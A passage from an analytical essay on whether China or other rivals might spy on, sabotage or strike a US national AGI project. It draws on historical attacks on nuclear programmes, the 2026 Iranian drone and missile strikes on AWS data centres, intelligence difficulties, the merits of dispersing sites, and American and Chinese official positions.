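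The United States then went to war with Iran again. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. But Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair the damaged sites, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had also told Congress that Iran was not trying to rebuild its enrichment capability. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave other reasons, including Iran's build-up of missiles and drones and an expected Israeli attack. The case resembles the attacks on weak evidence that Debs and Monteiro's model predicts, although nuclear weapons were not the only stated reason for the war.

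Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Trump has also repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which alarmed analysts again in September, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

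Estimates of the delay are tentative. Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than four decades, says in Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage may delay Iran by only another two or three years. It is also unclear whether Iran is trying harder to build a bomb. Raw Story's *Trump just turbocharged Iran's nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on American intelligence assessments, that the war may have made an Iranian bomb more likely. That account is second-hand. It also concerns Iran's intentions, whereas Grossi was describing construction, so Iran may want a bomb more than it did but be less able to build one.

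### Restraint between major powers

The Soviet Union responded to the original Manhattan Project by spying on it. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed on secrets from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the one the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

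The Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, but no evidence has emerged that it tried to sabotage it. It had little reason or ability to do so, since it was allied with the United States against Germany and could not have bombed New Mexico. The project was also secret, so Soviet leaders did not have to respond to a public declaration that it was aimed at them. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals will spy on a national AGI project, but only weak evidence that they will not sabotage or attack it.

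Once the United States had nuclear weapons, a Soviet bomb would end its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash think a state in that position has more reason to attack than one trying to catch up. Some prominent people wanted to attack. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

The American government decided against a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. NSC 68, a secret policy paper from April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It also argued that bombing was unlikely to make the Soviet leadership surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. That September, the US Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he talked to a reporter about destroying Soviet atomic sites.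 Eisenhower's administration formally ruled out preventive war in 1954. By then, Soviet scientists had tested a thermonuclear device, so the best opportunity for an American attack had passed.

China's programme was a much easier target. Fuhrmann recounts that Kennedy was deeply worried about it and that his officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. In July 1963, Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese or tolerate an American attack. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one the following month.

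A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power and that an attack would only delay it. American intelligence was also poor. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid on the suspected plutonium plant might have achieved little.

All three conditions in Fuhrmann and Kreps's study were present. China was autocratic, had fought the United States in Korea and opposed it on nearly everything. Yet the United States did not attack. The conditions can therefore be used to identify governments that are likely to consider an attack, but not to predict which will carry one out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the US deliberations over striking China, along with Russell's proposal, to show that fear of a rising rival can tempt states into preventive action. Russell's proposal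 did not lead to an attack either.

Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their shared border in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities but did not. No major power is known to have come closer to attacking the nuclear programme of another that already had the bomb.

#### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is in some ways a closer parallel to a national AGI project than the Manhattan Project. In March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced on television that he wanted a defence against ballistic missiles that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". If it worked, the United States could attack the Soviet Union without fear of retaliation. The Soviet leadership knew about the plan years before anyone could build it.

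The Soviet Union condemned Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile defence system, spied on it and studied ways to defeat it. Soviet scientists advised that decoys and additional warheads would cost much less than the American defences. The Soviet government also funded its own space weapons, and in May 1987 a test version of a laser platform failed to reach orbit. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but promised to share the technology. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. In 1987, he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without getting the limits he had wanted on SDI.

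The Soviet Union is not known to have attacked or physically sabotaged any part of the US Strategic Defense Initiative. It had time to respond in other ways, and its experts were confident that they could overcome a missile shield. A state facing a rival's superintelligence project might lack that time or that confidence. The early 1980s were still dangerous. In November 1983, a NATO exercise that simulated the release of nuclear weapons alarmed some Soviet officials, though historians disagree about how alarmed they were. A publicly announced AGI project could worsen a crisis that began over something else, even if no state decided to attack the project.

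### What carries over to AGI

Nuclear weapons do not fully protect a state from attack. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona and missed, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment by the United States and its allies, so it had less to lose than a country at peace. The same reasoning supports Delaney's view that a Chinese attack on American AI would seem less outlandish during a war over Taiwan.

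Timing would also make it difficult to stop an AGI project. Of the 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those that delayed a programme came well before the target was close to a bomb. Early attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law. A government worried about superintelligence might have to strike while the project still looked like ordinary commercial computing. If it waited for convincing evidence, as players of the simulation game Intelligence Rising tended to, it might be too late. There is also no agreed measure of how close a project is to superintelligence, whereas nuclear inspectors could measure uranium enrichment, and everyone agreed that 60 percent was closer to a weapon than 5 percent.

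Rebecca Gibbons (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026) thinks that comparisons with nuclear weapons have already distorted policy, and notes that US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She examines command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself, which she considers neglected aspects of the comparison. Command and control seems to her a real likeness, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful technology to the public, and a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas a released AI model does harm later, through the people who misuse it.

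This difference weakens the case for expecting an attack on a private laboratory. Bombing its data centres would not recall the models it had already released, and a rival's own companies may be using them. The difference Gibbons describes is less reassuring about a national project, because a government would remove much of it by taking control of the most advanced systems, keeping them secret and giving them a military purpose. The nuclear analogy may describe AI poorly today but become more accurate if policymakers act on it.

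Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would be a graver threat than a new weapon because it would speed up all later military innovation. They suggest that if only one state had it, a rival might be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Conquistadors. Johnson could tolerate a Chinese bomb because the United States would still have had a far larger arsenal. A Chinese leader who accepted the Aztec comparison could not expect China's arsenal to offer similar security if only the United States had superintelligence.

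A government that believed a rival's AGI project threatened its survival would have a stronger motive to act than Washington had in 1964, when it considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Its motive would be closer to that of Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, who said after the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor that inaction would have led to another Holocaust. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. In none of these cases did a government both believe its survival was at stake and face a rival that could destroy it in return. The Soviet Union came closest when Reagan planned a missile shield, but Soviet scientists did not believe the shield would work.

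## Whether rivals could see and stop the project

A government that wanted to stop an American AGI project would have to find it, judge how close it was to success, damage it, and then keep the Americans from recovering. A rival that could easily find the project might still fail at the other three tasks.

### Finding the buildings

Rivals could easily find the project, at least while AI depends on very large data centres. Developers now measure the planned capacity of these sites in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, thought the United States might need to start building a fully secure data centre of this size within months. A complex planned in the United Arab Emirates would have a capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of it but had not signed a lease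 well over a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

Sites like these need land, power lines and cooling equipment on a scale that is hard to hide. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, makes the same point about ordinary cloud data centres in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). A rival would not need spy satellites to see them. After Iran said it had hit two Amazon data centres in Bahrain in July 2026, Bloomberg confirmed the damage with images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which anyone can download. Drecksler (2026), in *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*, adds that the images did not show how severe the damage was.

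Wildeford and Delaney think that concealed data centres, or better ways of spreading the computing over many places, might in future allow a country to develop AGI in relative secrecy. Secrecy would be hardest for the kind of project Aschenbrenner wants, which would use every available GPU. Customers would notice if a large share of the country's AI chips stopped serving them, and foreign analysts would soon hear about it.

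It is much harder to tell from outside what a data centre is used for. When Iran first struck Amazon's data centres, it very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used them, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute. Cloud companies do not publish client lists or the locations where they run each client's work, and they can move that work between sites. A rival would have similar trouble telling whether a data centre was training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

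### Judging how close it is

Under MAIM, states would watch one another's chips, computing power and data centres. An essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that these are unreliable measures of progress toward superintelligence. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph any of them. The essay's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

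Progress might also come in bursts, so that a laboratory makes a breakthrough and uses it before anyone abroad understands what has happened. Rivals would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. The essay suggests that China can monitor American work more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese work, because American laboratories are poorly secured, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Americans do benefit from the Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models.

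Spies could fill some of the gaps, but a spy who can measure a project's progress can often steal its secrets too, and the government being watched cannot know which the spy intends. That government would also have reason to spread false information that understated its progress. A rival that discovered the deception would find it hard to believe anything reassuring.

A government can make two mistakes with evidence like this. It might attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud service that needed many chips, and start a needless war. Or it might miss the real AGI project and act too late. A government that considers domination by a rival worse than war will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real threat.

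False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intelligence agency is watching 1,000 large AI projects, of which 50 are sprints for superintelligence. It flags 90 percent of the sprints and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other projects. That produces 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three alarms are false. If half of the projects were sprints, the same error rates would make nine in ten alarms correct.

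If Washington declared that it was racing to build AGI through a national project, Chinese analysts would have good reason to take seriously an ambiguous report that they might have dismissed if it were about a private company. But the declaration would do little to help them judge how close the project was to success, which they would need to know to time an attack.

If both countries have projects, fear of an attack can itself cause one. Each might expect to be attacked once its own project seemed close to superintelligence, and so decide to attack first. Such an attack would be preemptive rather than preventive.

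Hendrycks and Khoja answer this objection as they answered the RAND analysts, by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They think MAIM would help because states would be expected to discuss what alarms them and let others verify what they are doing. They mention checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

Even if an intelligence recursion takes months or years, as they expect, a rival can respond in time only if it knows the recursion has started. A laboratory could start one by putting its existing AI systems to work on research, using chips it already had in buildings that foreign satellites had been photographing for years. Inspectors might detect this, but AI-assisted inspection methods are still at an early stage. The essay in AI Frontiers warns that these methods may not be ready before AI has passed the critical thresholds.

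### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Until 2026, nobody had much evidence about what a military attack would do to a large commercial data centre. On 1 March that year, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain by striking nearby. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. According to Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, military action had never before disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

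The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres no more than 100 kilometres apart, so that the others can take over if one fails. Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* that the attack badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and left the third under strain from extra traffic. One zone in Bahrain was also affected. The outage disrupted about a dozen core services and affected banks that relied on them. AP judged the disruption localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures, which had caused outages around the world.

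On 2 April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain, in their first action against what they called American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). A second zone failed that month, which took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. On 30 April, AWS told customers to recover their work from backups in other regions and said repairs would take several months, according to BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*. More missiles followed in July, when the conflict monitor ACLED, cited by ICT Business, recorded two strikes on a site in Askar and one on another in Zallaq.

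By 15 September, AWS had concluded that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS was still working on the other two zones more than six months after the attack and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. AWS said in a statement quoted in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) that most customers in the UAE region had been able to resume work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

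The governments involved treated the attacks as part of the wider war. After the first strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Bahrain's interior ministry announced in April that civil defence crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility, according to Republic Bharat's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. The UAE has been considering underground data centres. The United States was already bombing Iran, so its later strikes do not show how it would respond to an attack on a data centre alone. AzerNEWS' *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that the Revolutionary Guards presented their July attack as retaliation for American strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant.

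The attacks showed that a state much weaker than China can put large data centres out of service for more than half a year. Security at such sites consists of guards, fences and cameras, which are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop missiles.

Iran's attacks are much weaker evidence that a rival would attack an AGI project. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to learn what its enemies used the sites for, and to disrupt daily life. None of these aims involves slowing AI. Iran was also at war, and its targets were within range of its drones. China could reach a site in the American interior only with long-range weapons that Washington might mistake for the start of a nuclear attack.

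### Exposure to spies and saboteurs

A rival might be able to do serious damage without missiles. Harris and Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises on the security risks of AI, spent a year studying how a government superintelligence project might work. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data centre executives and researchers at leading laboratories, and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI laboratory in the United States.

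Insiders at AI labs had earlier told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said his colleagues joked that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything they did. Security has improved somewhat since then, but Harris and Harris think it is still not good enough to keep out Chinese intelligence. They add that China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does, since American agencies cannot legally spy on American companies.

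Chinese spying on a private laboratory would make a false alarm about it less likely, because analysts could check what they saw from outside against what the spies told them. If a national project shut the spies out, China would lose that check just as the work became more threatening.

Hardware is the other weakness. American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, many of which a hostile government could compromise for surveillance or sabotage. Most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. Even a well-guarded national project would have the same weaknesses if it bought the same equipment as everyone else.

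Several of the intelligence professionals Harris and Harris interviewed described a realistic way for an American company to lose the race. China would watch the company approach superintelligence and steal what it needed to reproduce the work. It would then sabotage the American effort in ways that were hard to trace and give the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. If they are right, neither the theft nor the sabotage would require an open attack.

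Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the public version of the report is partly redacted, so outsiders cannot check the claim that every laboratory is compromised. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite show persistent espionage with some successes. For example, a Chinese hacking group targeted OpenAI employees with fraudulent emails, and a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. These cases do not show that China could stop a project whenever it chose.

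Harris and Harris think these weaknesses need fixing whether or not there is a national project. If there is one, they want it to work from the start with intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects in rival countries. Such a project would threaten China's AI industry long before it produced a superintelligence, so Beijing could want to retaliate without believing any forecast about AGI.

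### Whether the damage would last

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage could reliably stop a determined country. A state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training to another. Cyberattacks might not halt development completely. If developers learn to train large models across many locations, no single building will be essential. A determined government could also put its data centres underground or in other places that are hard to attack. A rival unsure that its attack would work has less reason to risk American retaliation.

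AWS's experience supports part of this argument. Its customers lost data they had kept in only one place, but most had copies elsewhere or made them in time. A trained model is also a set of files, so a project that stored its weights in several secure places could lose a whole data centre and still have its best model. However, each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal the model.

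Most of the project's knowledge would survive too. Engineers who have trained a frontier model know which methods worked and which failed, so they would spend less on experiments the second time. Braut-Hegghammer's work on nuclear programmes suggests that experienced countries recover fastest from an attack and may try harder afterwards.

Computing power is much harder to replace. AWS customers could go elsewhere because they needed only a small part of a worldwide network, but a national AGI project might need most of the country's advanced chips. Delaney notes in his later review that computing power is currently very centralised and relatively easy to destroy. Making new chips depends on supply chains that Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block for months or years. If the attack came during a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, replacements might not arrive at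 all.

An attack can also leave a model intact but make it less useful. If American officials suspected that someone had tampered with a system during training, they might not trust it with military work. Delaney points out that a believable claim of tampering could create the same doubt, so China might not have to tamper with anything. The project would then have to check the model or train it again.

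Even a temporary delay could be enough for China to take the lead. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. An attack that delayed an American project by eight months would then have put China ahead, assuming its own work continued undisturbed.

#### Going underground

The obvious response is to harden the project against attack, but it is unclear how much time and money that would take. Hendrycks and Khoja, who doubt that frontier data centres can easily be put underground, say that protecting a project would take enough time and effort to make it much less competitive. Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military programme might harden its project anyway. Neither pair gives an estimate in dollars or months. Delaney later wrote only that defending against attacks would take "a lot of time, effort, and money",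 which might let China catch up.

Harris and Harris, who come closest to giving a timetable, say that builders have to wait years for essential infrastructure and that many of the security measures a superintelligence project needs would take months to years to put in place. They also argue that nobody can add security to a finished system. Their claims are about secure sites in general, and an underground site would presumably take longer because builders would have to excavate it and find a way to remove up to a gigawatt of heat.

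If the United States led by only six months and stopped work until a secure site was ready, it would probably lose its lead. The project would more likely keep training in ordinary data centres while the underground one was being built. It would then remain exposed for years, and a rival could see from the digging that it was running out of time to stop the project.

Rivals could also detect an underground site, because it would need power lines and some way of releasing heat at the surface. But the earth above would protect the chips and make it harder for foreign analysts to tell what kind of project it was.

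### One site or several

Spreading a national project across several sites helps less than one might expect. The table compares a project at one site with a project divided equally among five. It shows the chance that an attack stops the project if the attacker strikes every site once and each strike independently has an 80 or 50 percent chance of success.

| Arrangement | Strikes succeed 80% of the time | Strikes succeed 50% of the time |
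|---|---|---|
| One site | 80% | 50% |
| Five sites, all needed | More than 99% | 97% |
| Five sites, any three needed | 94% | 50% |
| Five sites, any two needed | 74% | 19% |
| Five sites, any one enough | 33% | 3% |

Five sites are safer than one only if the project can continue after losing most of them. That requires a lot of spare computing power, which a project in a close race would be tempted to use for training. AWS's Bahrain region had three zones and went offline after losing two. But dispersal does force an attacker to hit five places instead of one, which a government hoping to keep the fighting limited would find much harder to justify. The table also doesn't account for repairs between attacks.

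Dispersal partly protects a private industry, since an attacker might not choose the company closest to superintelligence. Consolidating the companies into one project would remove that uncertainty. Foreign agencies would have one organisation to watch and one set of staff to recruit from, and if the chips also moved to one site, military planners would know where to strike.

A national project could also lose some legal protection. According to RUSI, a data centre that a company runs for civilian customers is civilian infrastructure under the laws of war, while one that the armed forces own or operate is a lawful target. The law is less clear about sites that serve both civilian and military purposes. A peacetime attack on a government project would still be an illegal use of force, but if China were already at war with the country running the project, it would need no special legal justification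 for attacking a military AGI site.

In exchange, the project would get better protection. A government can vet staff using intelligence that no company has, inspect imported equipment, place air defences around a site, and threaten retaliation in its own name. Companies also have weak incentives to protect themselves. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he thought the company's leaders had decided to accept poor security because the government would punish them lightly at most, whereas they could lose everything by falling behind. This was one man's guess, but government control could fix the problem he described.

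Vetting and inspection mainly stop spies and saboteurs, who are also the most likely attackers. Air defences might stop a few drones or missiles, but the UAE had them too, and Iranian drones still reached two data centres there on the first morning. All of these measures would take time to set up, so a project that moved its chips to one site at the start would face the full danger of concentration before it had much of the protection.

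A government could put the companies' existing data centres under a single security service, with common rules for staff and equipment, without moving the chips. Rivals would still have to find and hit many sites, and the laboratories would be harder to steal from. But the government would have more buildings to guard and more people to vet, and it could not hide the whole effort in one compound.

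## What governments and their advisers have said and done

Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. In the order, published as the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he described his administration's efforts to win an AI race and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". This apparently did not provoke a rival, so comparing an AI programme to the Manhattan Project is probably not enough to do so.

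The order puts the Department of Energy, which also oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, in charge of an AI platform for scientific research. The platform combines federal datasets, the national laboratories' computers and robotic equipment for experiments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. Scientists will use it to train foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics. A president cannot appropriate money by executive order, so this one mostly pools data and machines the government already had, and any large expansion depends on Congress.

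Unlike the project Aschenbrenner described, the programme does not merge the leading AI companies, take over their chips or aim at superintelligence. It does have a military side, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes as covering the nuclear stockpile and "defense-ready" materials. Chinese analysts might also be suspicious of its automated research, which an intelligence recursion would require. But the platform is for scientists in general, and private companies still make the most capable American models.

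Beijing appears not to have publicly protested against the Genesis Mission, and nobody has publicly reported an attempt to sabotage it. This is weak evidence about how China would treat a real AGI project. Hendrycks and colleagues predict sabotage of a bid for superintelligence, and the Genesis Mission is not one. The mission has also barely started, whereas players of Intelligence Rising mostly attacked when a rival was about to finish.

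Successful sabotage may also stay secret. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 30 percent chance that a rival would sabotage a project in its first year, and a 20 percent chance that the public would hear about any such sabotage. After a year without news, the analyst should still put the chance of sabotage at about 26 percent (0.24 ÷ 0.94). A year without news would rule out a missile strike, but few people expected one so early.

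China may also have already believed most of what the Manhattan Project comparison implied. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Trump telling reporters in July 2026 that America had to be "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence" and that whoever won the race would probably "win, period". An essay on China-US Focus, a website run from Hong Kong, describes American policy since Trump's first term as a continuous strategy to lead in AGI, and even calls Stargate, the private data-centre venture, the cornerstone of a federal executive order. Readers who already regard private data centres as government policy would be less shocked by an official announcement of a national project than its critics suppose. They might still be alarmed if the government pooled the chips and closed the laboratories to outsiders.

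Most of the Chinese conduct on public record is theft. Lohn (2026), testifying to the USCC, described the theft of AI as part of a long series of Chinese hacks of American companies and government agencies, alongside programmes to recruit people with specialised knowledge. He noted that many AI developers are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and make money by giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. Years of theft without sabotage do not show that China would hold back in a crisis. A government stealing from a laboratory has some reason to keep it running, but hackers who break in to copy a model can also damage it later.

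### American analysts consider attacking China

The most explicit recent discussion of attacking an AGI project comes from Washington and concerns a Chinese project. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by former White House official Jacob Stokes, examines how the United States and China might behave if AGI were imminent or already existed. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank with close ties to the American government. Stokes treats the arrival of AGI as an assumption, not a prediction, and calls his analysis "informed speculation".

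Stokes considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. A country that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI with infiltrators or cyberattacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His final option is to destroy data centres with missiles and bombs. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that conventional munitions could do this. Stokes calls it the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to escalation, and warns that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

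Stokes's recommendations are more cautious than some of the press coverage, which made the paper sound like a call to bomb China. He wants the government to run an exercise on whether, when and how Washington should act against a Chinese AGI programme. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

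The exercise's stated purpose would cover both a scenario in which China was ahead and one in which America already had AGI and wanted to keep China from getting it. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack more likely in the second scenario.

Two of Stokes's other conclusions weaken the case for a strike. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. He also warns that AGI might arrive gradually or without anyone outside noticing. A president might therefore have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power without knowing whether it had AGI or how much difference AGI would make.

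China could use the same list of options against the United States. The terms "laggard state" and "leading state" do not refer to particular countries, and most estimates put China behind. Nobody outside China knows whether its military planners have written something similar. American think tanks publish such ideas to influence policy, but Chinese planners would probably keep theirs secret, so the public record may exaggerate how much more interested Washington is in attacking than Beijing.

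There is better evidence that American officials hold the beliefs that might lead to an attack. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Policy circles in Washington adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to the first country to get it. These ideas are close to the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack.

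People can hold those beliefs and still favour restraint. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted the United States to compete with China commercially and militarily but be open to narrow talks on superintelligence, and perhaps to a treaty if both sides could verify it.

#### The Chinese response

The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, replied to Stokes in September. It called his report "highly inflammatory" and described talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and promised that "China will not let this fantasy succeed".

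The writers treated the paper as a sign of what Washington might do. They noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later worked in the White House, and they worried that Stokes's ideas could reach official policy in the same way. Chinese readers have less reason than Americans to trust the distinction between a think tank's exercise and a government's plan. A government document discussing the same options would probably cause a stronger reaction.

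Still, the reaction was only verbal. The writers concluded that the world urgently needed open cooperation on AI, and later that month China's president, Xi Jinping, travelled to Washington and agreed to talks about it. The writers did not discuss whether China would ever attack an American project. Their comparison of strikes on data centres to terrorism made such an attack slightly harder for Beijing to justify, but a newspaper article would probably not stop a government that feared for its survival.

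### What Chinese leaders believe about AGI

Delaney thinks China would probably expect to be disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence, but specialists disagree about how much Chinese leaders care about AGI today. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and that achieving AGI is not their goal. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits his account, since its main targets concern how widely people and businesses adopt AI.

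Others think Beijing is more interested in AGI than this suggests. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the government considers AGI both attainable and necessary, and is pursuing it while also spreading ordinary AI. It cites a statement by Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence is the ultimate goal. A company head's ambitions are weak evidence of the Party's, but the paper also draws on policy documents.

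Some of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In his newsletter, High Capacity, Chan discusses a Beijing city government policy to promote the technology. The policy supports computing infrastructure, data, models and applications, much as any other AI policy would, and does not anticipate a radical transformation of society. The Politburo, the Party's senior decision-making body, used the same term in April 2023 when it called for more attention to the technology. Translating the term as "AGI" may therefore make an ordinary industrial policy look like a race for superintelligence.

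Chinese technology executives are much less ambiguous. Chan notes that many talk openly about pursuing AGI. One is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who met Xi in 2025. If ideas about AGI spread from companies to officials in Washington, they could do the same in Beijing.

Many Chinese researchers also take AGI seriously. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined hundreds of papers and found that a broad group of credible Chinese scholars was pursuing AGI under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage". China's State Council had used that phrase in its 2017 plan, but about AI in general. The phrase shows that Beijing wants to develop AI early, but not that it expects the first country to reach AGI to dominate the others.

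China may also expect AGI to come from somewhere other than a huge American data centre. *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) documents state support for "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots, drones and other machines, partly as a path to AGI. It contrasts China's interest in several possible paths with the American preference for large models. A Chinese official who thought robots were the better path might regard an American crash programme as an expensive mistake. China's interest in several paths also makes Stokes's last option less promising, because bombing the country's largest data centres could miss some of the important research.

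Stokes thinks each of the competing interpretations is partly right. He writes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not a guiding goal for China's AI community, as it is for Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

Most of this evidence concerns whether China wants AGI, which is different from whether it fears an American one. A government might fund AGI research as it funds nuclear fusion, without believing that the first country to succeed would dominate the others. A government with little interest in AGI might still panic if an American system broke into its military networks. There is little public evidence about whether China fears American AGI. The Chinese armed forces have written a good deal about "intelligentised" warfare, but this mostly means using AI for drones, targeting and faster decisions, none of which requires AGI.

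Chinese leaders therefore probably do not see AGI as a decisive threat now, and that alone makes an attack on a newly started American project unlikely. Their view could change quickly, as Washington's did after ChatGPT. Delaney's estimate depends on what China will believe when superintelligence looks close, so China's current doubts do not refute it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

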